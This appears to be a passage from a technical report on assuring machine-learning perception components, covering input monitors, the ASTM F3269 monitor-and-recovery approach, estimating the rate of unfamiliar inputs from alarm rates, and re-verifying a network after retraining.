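Cima and colleagues disagree with the idea behind ASTM F3269 that a well-verified monitor and recovery function can compensate for weaker evidence about the network. They accept that this can work where a simple recovery exists, as it may for a taxiing aircraft. But they argue that recognizing a dangerous situation can be as hard as the network's task, and that developers may get a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the monitored system. Even a perfect monitor would only detect that the network had failed, and the aircraft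 would still lack the function. They therefore want the network, the tracking software and the input monitor to have a high assurance level together.

Daedalean sells aviation systems based on machine learning, so it has an interest in the view that a neural network can meet a high assurance level, but its argument is convincing for input monitors. An input monitor accepts most familiar images, including those on which the network makes errors, so evidence that the network performs well on familiar images has to come from the network itself. An independent check on the output, such as the satellite position in Cofer's taxiing system, can catch errors on familiar images too, so it gives a better reason to accept weaker evidence about the network.

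### From recorded alarms to renewed verification

The safety case relies on assumptions about operation that may stop being true. Vardal and colleagues treat monitor alarms as possible signs that this has happened. In their process, called transfer assurance, developers deploy the component together with its safety case and monitors. When the monitors detect a change in the system or its surroundings that invalidates the safety case, developers analyse the change and update the component or the argument.

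One assumption they can check is the frequency of unfamiliar inputs. If the monitor rejects a share f of familiar inputs and misses a share m of unfamiliar ones, the overall alarm rate A is

A = (1 − u) × f + u × (1 − m), which gives u = (A − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the invented example, f is 1%, m is 10% and u is 0.1%, so the monitor should reject about 1.09% of inputs. If the recorded rate rises to 1.5% and f and m have not changed, u has risen to about 0.56%. The part of the error that comes from unfamiliar inputs is then more than five times the value assumed in the safety case. But a dirty lens or a new camera could also raise the rate by increasing false alarms, so somebody has to look at a sample of the rejected images before concluding that u has risen.

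The monitor raises no alarm for the unfamiliar inputs it accepts, so to find them the operator also has to save a random sample of accepted images and have people label them. In the example, only about 1 image in 10,000 is both unfamiliar and accepted, so a random sample of 30,000 would contain about three. The operator would find problems faster by saving images from moments when the driver braked unexpectedly or another sensor gave a conflicting result, but those images would not give an unbiased estimate of how common the problems are.

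Developers can then add the labelled images to the training data, but the updated network is a new component as far as the evidence is concerned. They need to:

- test it on images that they did not use for retraining, including new examples of the condition that caused the alarms;
- repeat the robustness proofs, because a proof applies only to the exact weights it examined;
- refit the monitor if necessary, set its threshold again and repeat its tests;
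- update the ODD, the estimate of u and the safety case.

Refitting the monitor can remove useful protection. Suppose a car's monitor raises alarms about camels, and the developers add 200 camel images to the training data of both the detector and the monitor. The monitor may then accept camels as familiar, even if the detector still misses many of them. The developers should measure the retrained detector's error rate on new camel images before they let the monitor accept camels.
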